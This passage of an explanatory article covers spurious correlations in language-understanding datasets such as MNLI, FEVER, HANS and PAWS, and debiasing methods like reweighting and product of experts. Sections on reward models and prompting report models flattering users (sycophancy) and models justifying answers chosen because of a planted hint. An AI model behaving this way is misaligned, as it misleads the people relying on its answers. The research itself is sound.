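# Spurious correlations in natural language understanding models and feature decorrelation with random Fourier features

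## What is a spurious correlation in a language dataset, and how is reliance on it measured?

Natural language understanding is the part of natural language processing that deals with what a text means. Researchers mostly study it with labelled datasets. People label many thousands of texts with the right answers, a model trains on most of them, and its accuracy on the rest is used to measure how well it does the task. A spurious correlation, or dataset bias, is an association between a surface property of the text and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on it will do well on test data from the same source ("in-distribution" data) and worse on data where the association has changed ("out-of-distribution" data).

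### Two tasks

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral covers everything else. The usual training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowdworkers read a premise from one of ten genres of American English, such as telephone calls, travel guides and government reports, and wrote three sentences: one that had to be correct given the premise, one that might be, and one that could not be. For example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" is paired with the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" and labeled contradiction.

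The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. The test data are split into a "matched" part from the same five genres and a "mismatched" part from the other five. Researchers treat both parts as in-distribution because the hypotheses were produced in the same way, even though the topics differ.

In fact verification, the model receives a claim and a piece of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. For example, the claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" has the label "refutes" when the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network. *FEVER* (2018) introduced the standard dataset, also called FEVER. Annotators made its 185,445 claims by revising sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, according to *CFEVER* (2024),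 which presents a Chinese counterpart. The full task includes finding the evidence, but in work on spurious correlations the model generally receives an evidence sentence along with the claim.

In both datasets, people wrote sentences on request, often with a particular label in mind, and people who write many sentences this way develop habits.

### How a BERT classifier works

Most of the experiments on this topic use BERT, a model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to predict whether one passage follows another. The model can then be fine-tuned for a task by adding a single layer and training further on labelled examples. BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but research on removing spurious correlations developed using it, and its scores are still the common reference point. The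 base version classifies a sentence pair in four steps.

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The two sentences go in as one sequence with a separator between them, and an artificial token named CLS (for "classification") goes in front.
2. Each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers, one after another, recompute every vector from all the vectors in the sequence.
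3. After the last layer, the vector at the CLS position stands for the whole pair. This is the sentence vector, $z$.
4. A classifier multiplies $z$ by one list of 768 weights per label, $w_k$, which gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p_k = \exp(w_k \cdot z) / \sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot z)$.

Training usually measures how wrong the model's output is with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million parameters to reduce the average loss. Because the loss depends only on $p_y$, it is the same whether the model reached that probability by comparing the two sentences or by relying on the word "not".

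A *feature* is one of the 768 coordinates of $z$ and has no guaranteed meaning. A *cue* is a surface property of the text, such as a negation word or the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Papers often call cues "biased features", which causes confusion when a method operates on $z$. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the vectors of the other tokens carry contextual information that $z$, the CLS vector, discards.

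### A correlation in the data and a model's use of it

Some spurious correlations are easy to count. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) searched the claims in FEVER for two-word phrases that correlate with one label. Training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes" 83% of the time, and those containing "yet to" 90% of the time. But the correct label for a claim such as "Aristotle did not visit Athens" depends on the evidence, not on the phrase "did not". The correlation arose because annotators found it easiest to write false claims by negating true ones.

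Word overlap is similarly correlated with the label in natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label is entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and non-entailment in 261. Together they make up under 1% of the training set, so a feature can correlate strongly with a label even when few examples contain it.

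These counts measure the association in the data, but not whether a given model relies on it. A model could in principle learn the task properly despite the association. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that every label can be correct and the problem can still lie in the mix of examples. Besides counting, researchers need one kind of experiment to measure how well a model could do using cues alone, and another to test whether a trained model relies on them.

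### Guessing the label from half the input

The first kind of experiment withholds part of the input. Deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis requires both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than always predicting the most frequent label.

Gururangan and colleagues tried this with fastText, a simple text classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, an older inference dataset built on photo captions, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched part and 52.3% on the mismatched part, compared with about 35% for that baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on both parts of MNLI. They also tested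 eight other datasets, and across all ten the hypothesis-only model beat the baseline on six and matched it on four.

Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, contradicting hypotheses tend to contain negation, neutral ones tend to add a purpose, and entailed ones tend to be vague. For one premise, about a woman selling bamboo sticks who talks to two men on a loading dock, the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", the neutral one says she sells them to provide for her family, and the entailed one refers to "at least three people". Sentence length also helps predict the label, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and entailed ones short. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top words for contradiction. Using language models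 instead of crowdworkers to write the hypotheses does not obviously help, because *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data.

FEVER has the same weakness. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on claims without any evidence and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. World knowledge could explain part of this gap, since some claims can be checked from general knowledge and BERT was trained on Wikipedia. They tested a version of this explanation on a different network by replacing word vectors that encode some world knowledge with random ones. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of that network's advantage over a constant answer remained without this knowledge.

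None of this shows that a model given both sentences relies on spurious correlations. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scores 61.5% on FEVER without the evidence and 88.9% with it, so it clearly makes some use of the evidence.

### Test sets that break a cue

Researchers find out what a trained model relies on by testing it on examples where the cue no longer predicts the label. A test set built for this purpose is called a challenge set. Five challenge sets recur in this literature.

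**MNLI-hard**, the simplest test set, contains the MNLI test examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. A model that made the same predictions as that classifier would score zero on it, while random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Some examples may be hard for other reasons, such as an unclear premise, so a drop in accuracy on this set may not come entirely from reliance on cues.

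**HANS** tests whether models rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. Half of the hypotheses are entailed. Some of the non-entailed ones rearrange the words: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Others copy a run of adjacent words ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced") or a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"). HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%. The sentences are odd but fair, since three linguists averaged 97% accuracy and crowdworkers averaged 76%.

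**FEVER Symmetric, version 1**, prevents a model from using cues in the claim alone to predict the label. For each original claim-evidence pair, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair with the same label but the opposite facts. In the Telemundo example, the new claim calls it a Spanish-language network and the new evidence calls it an English-language one, so the label is again "refutes". Pairing each claim with the other claim's evidence gives two more pairs, both labeled "supports". Each claim now occurs once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the four pairs right. The set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals. **Version 2** adds new cases and has 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing, according to the dataset's project page by Schuster, Shah and colleagues.

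**PAWS** tests whether paraphrase models rely on word overlap, as HANS does for inference models. A paraphrase model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training data are pairs of questions from the website Quora, and few of these pairs share most of their words but differ in meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) produced such pairs by swapping words, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and had five people judge each pair. In the Quora part of PAWS, only 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases.

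### Where plain BERT stands

The table gives accuracies in percent for BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning. The MNLI and FEVER rows are the baseline from *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the DePro method. The PAWS row comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Challenge set | Cue it disables | Random guessing | BERT-base | BERT-base, in-distribution |
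|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-hard | words in the hypothesis | 33 | 75.9 | 84.3 (MNLI) |
| HANS | word overlap | 50 | 61.1 | 84.3 (MNLI) |
| FEVER Symmetric v1 | phrases in the claim | 50 | 55.2 | 85.4 (FEVER) |
| FEVER Symmetric v2 | phrases in the claim | 50 | 63.2 | 85.4 (FEVER) |
| PAWS (Quora part) | word overlap | 50 | 33.5 | 90.5 (Quora) |

The drops are larger than they look, except on MNLI-hard. Always guessing the most frequent label scores about 36% on MNLI, so 84.3% is about 48 points above that baseline, while 61.1% on HANS is only about 11 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. BERT still does well on MNLI-hard, which means it makes considerable use of the premise.

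The three MNLI-side numbers match those of Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, to the decimal, so they probably come from the same set of runs. On FEVER Symmetric v1, the same kind of model scores 57.9 in Utama and colleagues' experiments and 55.1 in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020). The set is small and results vary by a point or two with the random seed, so a two-point gain there is weak evidence that a method works.

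A claim-only model can score below the nominal chance level of 50% because Schuster and colleagues report accuracy only on the newly generated pairs, not the originals. Each group has three new pairs, and a claim-only model that was right about the original gets just one of them right, or 33%. This may be why a deliberately weak model in *Learning from others' mistakes* scored 43.1%.

The bigger problem is that average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. McCoy and colleagues broke down their BERT model's HANS results by correct label. The model scored between 95% and 99% on entailment examples, depending on the type of overlap, but only between 4% and 16% on non-entailment examples. It answered "entailment" almost every time, yet its average of about 55% makes it look as if it were guessing. Utama and colleagues found the same pattern on PAWS, with 96.9% accuracy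 on paraphrases and 9.8% on the rest.

A model with the opposite habit, always answering "non-entailment", would also get 50% on HANS. On the Quora part of PAWS, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, twice BERT's score. So a higher average on a challenge set can mean that a model has started to use word order, or only that it now answers "non-entailment" or "not a paraphrase" more often. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would distinguish these cases, but Dou and colleagues, like many others, give a single HANS figure per method.

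## Why do models rely on these correlations, and do larger models still do so?

A model comes to rely on a cue partly because of how people made the data and partly because of how training works.

### Sentences written to order

An annotator who needs a sentence that contradicts "A boy in a large pool" can deny it by writing "Nobody is in a pool". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled contradiction. As in FEVER, the likely reason is that negation takes little effort. The annotator gets the label before picking the word, so the label causes the cue.

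The instructions encouraged some of these habits. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the SNLI guidelines included an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". Its entailed hypothesis mentioned animals outdoors, and its neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the words most typical of entailment, and the habit of adding a purpose to neutral hypotheses also matches the example. Annotators also seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, which creates word overlap. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

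These correlations seem to come from asking anyone to write a sentence that fits a given label, rather than from crowdworkers' haste, because language models produce them too, and to a greater degree. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions given to SNLI's annotators. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses even did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own.

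Deleting examples to remove one spurious correlation can create another. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and would then predict those labels instead.

### What the loss rewards

Training lowers the average loss, and any property of the text that predicts the label helps with that. For example, all but 261 of the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap are entailments. If a model gives entailment a probability of one third on all of these pairs, its average cross-entropy loss on them is about 1.02, treating the other two labels as one. If it learns only to raise that probability to 0.89 when overlap is complete, the loss on these pairs falls to 0.34.

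The 261 exceptions only weakly discourage a model from relying on the correlation, because getting all of them wrong lowers training accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. Ordinary test data won't expose the problem either, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out for fake news and sarcasm detection.

Still, the loss can't be the whole explanation. A model that compared the two sentences properly would also get the 261 exceptions right, so its loss would be lower than that of a model using overlap alone. Something else must make overlap easier to use than a proper comparison.

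### Why large features win

One possible reason models rely on these correlations is the size of the features, meaning how much they vary from one example to the next. A feature is relevant if it determines the label wherever the task is posed, and irrelevant if it only accompanies the label in the training data. A feature that encodes word overlap is irrelevant, but it may vary much more than the relevant features do.

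Suppose a classifier predicts a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, from two features. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. Its margin on an example is $y$ times that sum, and it is trained to reach a margin of at least 1. The relevant feature always equals $y$. The irrelevant feature equals $5y$ in 95% of the examples and $-5y$ in the other 5%.

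A classifier that uses only the relevant feature needs a coefficient of 1 to reach a margin of 1. One that uses only the irrelevant feature needs a coefficient of just 0.2 to reach that margin on the majority. Training often adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, known as weight decay or ridge regularization, and stopping training early has a similar effect. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the relevant feature and $0.04\lambda$ for the irrelevant one, which is 25 times smaller.

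This reduction outweighs the errors if $\lambda$ is large enough. Let the loss on an example be the amount by which its margin falls short of 1. The relevant feature has a margin of at least 1 on every example, so its regularized loss is just the penalty, $\lambda$. The irrelevant feature has a margin of $-1$ on the minority, which is a shortfall of 2 on 5% of the examples, so its regularized loss is $0.1 + 0.04\lambda$. This is less than $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.104. If the minority makes up only 1% of the examples, the threshold drops to about 0.02.

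A classifier can use both features, but above the same threshold even the best combination gets the minority wrong. At $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, the best coefficients are about 0.28 for the relevant feature and 0.14 for the irrelevant one. On a minority example with $y = +1$, the sum is $0.28 - 0.72 = -0.44$, so the prediction is wrong. Whitening, which gives all features the same variance, would remove the irrelevant feature's advantage in this example.

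### Regularization and model size

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general version of this for regression with many features in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setting, every input has a relevant part, such as a boat, and an irrelevant part, such as the blue background behind it. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and compute the covariance $C$ between the model's new output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

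Their formula for $C$ is easier to read with just two features. Give the relevant feature a variance of 1 and the irrelevant one a variance of $v$, let $\alpha$ be the correlation between them, and let the label depend only on the relevant feature. The formula then becomes

$$C = \frac{\alpha^2 v \tau}{(1+\tau)(v+\tau) - \alpha^2 v},$$

where $\tau$ is the effective strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.5$, $C$ is 0.28 if both features have a variance of 1. It doubles to 0.56 if the irrelevant feature has a variance of 25, as a feature of scale 5 does. An unpenalized model that could see only the irrelevant feature would have a $C$ of 0.81.

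The formula gives $C = 0$ when there is no penalty, so plain linear regression with enough data learns no spurious correlation on average. A very strong penalty also drives $C$ towards zero, but only because it shrinks all of the model's outputs. Under Bombari and Mondelli's assumptions, the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution test loss lies between these extremes, where $C$ is positive and still increases with the penalty. The background helps to predict the label as long as boats in the test data also tend to have blue backgrounds, so a researcher who tunes a model on in-distribution data may also be tuning it to use the background.

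One experiment tested the role of variance on photographs of boats and trucks. The variance of the backgrounds originally lay in a few dominant directions. When it was partly evened out across directions, the models relied less on the background and their in-distribution loss went up.

As for model size, Bombari and Mondelli analyse a two-layer network with a random first layer that never changes, so that training only sets the output layer. If the network is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

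$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right).$$

Here $2d$ is the number of input dimensions, $n$ the number of training examples and $p$ the number of units in the first layer, while $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ describe how linear and how nonlinear the units are. A larger $p$ shrinks only the second term. The first remains even when $\lambda$ is zero, so a wide network behaves as if it had a penalty even without an explicit one. More training data reduces this implicit penalty.

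The theory covers networks that start from random weights, so it gives only limited evidence about language models. BERT and its successors start from pretrained weights, and pretraining changes the features themselves.

 

### Testing cues one at a time

Researchers can find out which cues a pretrained model uses by removing cues from the text and checking how its output changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this whole process, including the choice of cues, and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI.

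1. **Proposing cues.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. This produced 625 candidates for MNLI, of which 172 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate rules.
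2. **Checking the statistics.** The program runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests for an association with a label, correcting for the number of tests. The association has to appear again in a separate 30% of the examples. Ten cues made the final list.
3. **Screening the model.** For each cue, the program looks at examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the model chooses that label unusually often, the cue goes forward.
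4. **Editing the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The Python rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. The model counts as relying on the cue if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The table shows eight of the ten cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue, so a ratio of 1 means no association. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in the model's probability for the label after editing.

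| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Shift | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times the premise's length | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
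| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "All"-type word in one sentence, "none"-type in the other | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Is" or "there" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

So removing word overlap lowers the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. These figures are upper limits, because GPT-4o removes all the cues together when an example contains several, and an edit that takes out most of the shared words is bound to change other things too. The edits look sound. A human reviewer checked 100, half of them from a second task, and found that 94 kept the correct label.

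The last row gives only limited support to Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a model need not rely on a strong association in the data. They had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, the average shift was about as large as for negation words, and they calculated that the test had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is more convincing. BERT relies on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture but more pretraining, and without any special treatment it scores 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT. Most of its gain over BERT comes from non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, where BERT gets 10% right and RoBERTa 81%. RoBERTa still gets only 30% right on non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis copies a run of adjacent words from the premise.

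Better pretraining doesn't help with every cue, though. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested both models on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people correlate with the label "toxic". RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination of label and group where it does worst) was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%.

### What happens when training rebalances the discovered cues

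The same Python rules can sort the training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation word. Ravuru and Srivastava got their best HANS result by giving more weight to rare combinations of cue and label and training BERT alongside a small model whose only input was which cues were present. BERT's HANS score rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, and its MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. The result varied a good deal between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points on HANS.

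Rebalancing raised BERT's accuracy on rearranged non-entailed pairs, the examples that matter here, from 10% to 55%. But BERT still scored almost ten points below the untreated RoBERTa, so better pretraining helped more than rebalancing on this test.

In sentiment classification, by contrast, BERT relied on none of the cues tested. On two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, UNMASK found words such as "terrible" and "superb" with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these cues had enough examples for the editing test, and the average shifts were 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2. Rebalancing on the IMDB cues barely changed accuracy there, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

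Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. Another, simpler reason may be that a negative review has to stay negative after editing, so some other phrase must still express the opinion. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not that it ignores them. The test also used only one training run.

### Larger models, fine-tuned and prompted

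In large language models, reliance on spurious correlations depends on how people use the model. Fine-tuning on skewed data can bring it back, while the largest models, when prompted, make few obvious errors from such correlations on MNLI.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on data with planted cues. In one experiment, they inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. In another, they used a language model to rewrite short texts so that Shakespeare's style correlated with excitement and Hemingway's with neutral emotion. In a third, the fine-tuned models had to predict a beer's palate rating from texts that also contained an opinion of its aroma, and the two ratings always matched. They then reversed or broke each pattern in a second test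 set. The table gives macro F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the labels) multiplied by 100, first for test data with the same pattern as the training data and then for the changed data.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 63 → 31 | 51 → 47 | 72 → 16 | 56 → 46 |
| Author's style (emotions) | 64 → 19 | 57 → 26 | 50 → 16 | 57 → 20 |
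| Opinion of aroma (beer) | 91 → 69 | 80 → 77 | 79 → 70 | 67 → 44 |

The Llama models usually lost less performance than BERT, but the larger Llama model was not always more stable. Llama 2 13B's performance collapsed on "honestly", while the 7B version's barely changed. The 7B model also started 11 points below BERT, so it may have been stable partly because it learned less from the training data in general. These correlations are stronger than most natural ones, and the losses generally shrank when Zhou and colleagues weakened the correlations.

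Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a prompted model can't pick up MNLI's correlations by being fine-tuned on its training set. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with three Mistral models, on MNLI, HANS and other inference datasets. Most results were poor without examples in the prompt and much better with even one. Larger models generally did better.

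They also examined 40 of the 405B model's MNLI predictions that were marked as errors, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". The official label is contradiction, but Llama answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 human annotators. This is a disagreement about meaning, unlike BERT's tendency to answer "entailment" when the words match.

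Small models still do poorly on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompted Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3%, which is close to chance. Strengthening the parts of the network that process certain syntactic relations raised the score to 54.9%. The average score alone doesn't show whether word overlap causes the errors. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of 2026. Those models probably handle HANS well, but that is an extrapolation from the trend with size.

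Models can rely on other cues instead of word overlap, including statements in the prompt. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C" to the prompt led models to choose C whether or not it was right, and then to justify the choice.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a new cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent that could search the web or run code, and planted a marker in factual questions, for which searching is useful. When the marker later appeared in mathematics problems, the agent's search use rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. A marker planted in mathematics problems to suggest running code had almost no effect on one test set of factual questions and an effect of at most 3.8 points on another. The imbalance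 in the training data was the same in both cases, so here too a correlation in the data was not enough to predict what the model would learn.

### Reward models

Much of the old problem now occurs in reward models. A reward model gives an answer a score $r$, which developers use to train a language model. It usually learns from pairs of answers where a person or another model preferred one. The standard formula for the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)})$, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the preferred answer. This is a classification loss like the one for BERT, and it also favors cues that correlate with the labels. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, then giving higher scores to long answers lowers the loss.

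Spurious correlations do more harm in a reward model than in a classifier, because the language model trained with it learns to produce whatever it scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the original data.

Length is only one of the cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages, and the share of the answer's words that occur in the question, which is the same word-overlap cue found in natural language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a set of preference data for testing reward models, and found that the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer in mathematics.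 They measured this in the data and didn't test a reward model on it.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a spurious prefix to the training data of a standard reward model. The model was 11.4 points less accurate in-distribution and 5.8 points less accurate out-of-distribution than the same kind of model trained on clean data.

The best-documented natural cue is agreement with the user, or sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model gave the correct answer the highest score when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested an answer, all five showed a statistically significant bias towards it, though the four newer models did much better than an older one based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that for a substantial share of prompts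 containing a misconception, public reward models still scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake.

Written principles don't necessarily prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged answers against the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model scored answers on a list of named properties, so the researchers could see the weight and change it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy made the scores much less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

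Most reward models come with no such list, and correcting for one cue can shift the model's reliance to another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a correction for length is most likely to increase reliance on sycophancy and expressed confidence. Length is also sometimes a sign of a better answer. The paper cites an experiment in which two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

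## What is lost when biased examples are down-weighted?

Correcting for a cue can reduce accuracy in ordinary classifiers too. The most common correction in these classifiers is down-weighting, which reduces the share of the training loss that comes from examples the model can solve using a cue alone, so that it learns mainly from the others. Dou and colleagues object that examples containing a cue also contain evidence that would hold in any dataset, and that down-weighting makes the model learn less from this evidence as well. The effect depends on how many examples a method down-weights and whether the remaining ones contain the same evidence.

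### Finding the examples a cue can solve

Most methods first train a bias model, a deliberately limited classifier. They then down-weight the examples it classified correctly when they train the main model, which is the model researchers want to make robust.

If researchers know the cue, they can train the bias model on that cue alone, as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) did with measures of word overlap in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. If they only know which part of the input contains the cue, they can train the bias model on that part. The hypothesis-only and claim-only classifiers that revealed the problem in MNLI and FEVER can therefore serve as bias models.

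For unknown cues, the usual approach is to limit a general model in the hope that it learns the cues first. One way is to use a very small network, such as TinyBERT. Another is to cut training short. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses a full BERT as the bias model but trains it on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. Ten such models got 79% to 85% of the test pairs right where a simple word-overlap classifier succeeded, and 56% to 59% where it failed. They showed a similar gap for hypothesis-only cues, so they had learned both kinds of cue although neither was specified in advance. But even 56% is well above the 33% expected from guessing, so these bias models also solve many pairs by other means, perhaps including some real comparison of the sentences. The main model will learn less from those pairs too.

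Some methods train the bias model and the main model at the same time. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) builds the bias model from the main model's lower layers. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) prevents the bias model's loss from changing the parts the two models share, because the main model would otherwise learn the cues through them.

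Biased examples can also be identified without a bias model, by counting words. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of the examples containing it had the same label. By this standard, 41% of the training examples in LCQMC, a Chinese dataset of question pairs, contain a biased word, so down-weighting can affect a large part of a dataset.

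### From a bias model to a loss

Let $b_k$ be the bias model's probability for label $k$, $p_k$ the main model's, and $y$ the correct label. Example reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)\log p_y.$$

Product of experts combines the two models' outputs and computes the loss on the result:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad L = -\log \hat p_y.$$

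In the basic version, training changes only the main model, which then makes predictions alone at test time. Clark and colleagues justify the product by assuming that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid \text{input}) \propto \frac{P(y \mid \text{cue})\; P(y \mid \text{rest})}{P(y)}.$$

The denominator drops out if all labels are equally common. If the bias model supplies the first factor, then for the product to fit the data, the main model has to supply the second, which is a prediction that does not use the cue.

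A three-label case shows how strongly each method suppresses a biased example. Suppose the main model still gives every label a probability of one third, while the bias model gives the correct label 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The size of the gradient on the correct label's score measures how strongly training pushes that score up. In ordinary training it is $1 - p_y = 0.667$. Reweighting multiplies this by 0.1, which gives 0.067. Under product of experts, $\hat p$ equals $b$ as long as the main model is uniform, so the gradient's size is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The table adds two other cases.

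| Bias model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.950 |

With either method, an example that the bias model solves confidently counts about a tenth as much as one that it gets badly wrong.

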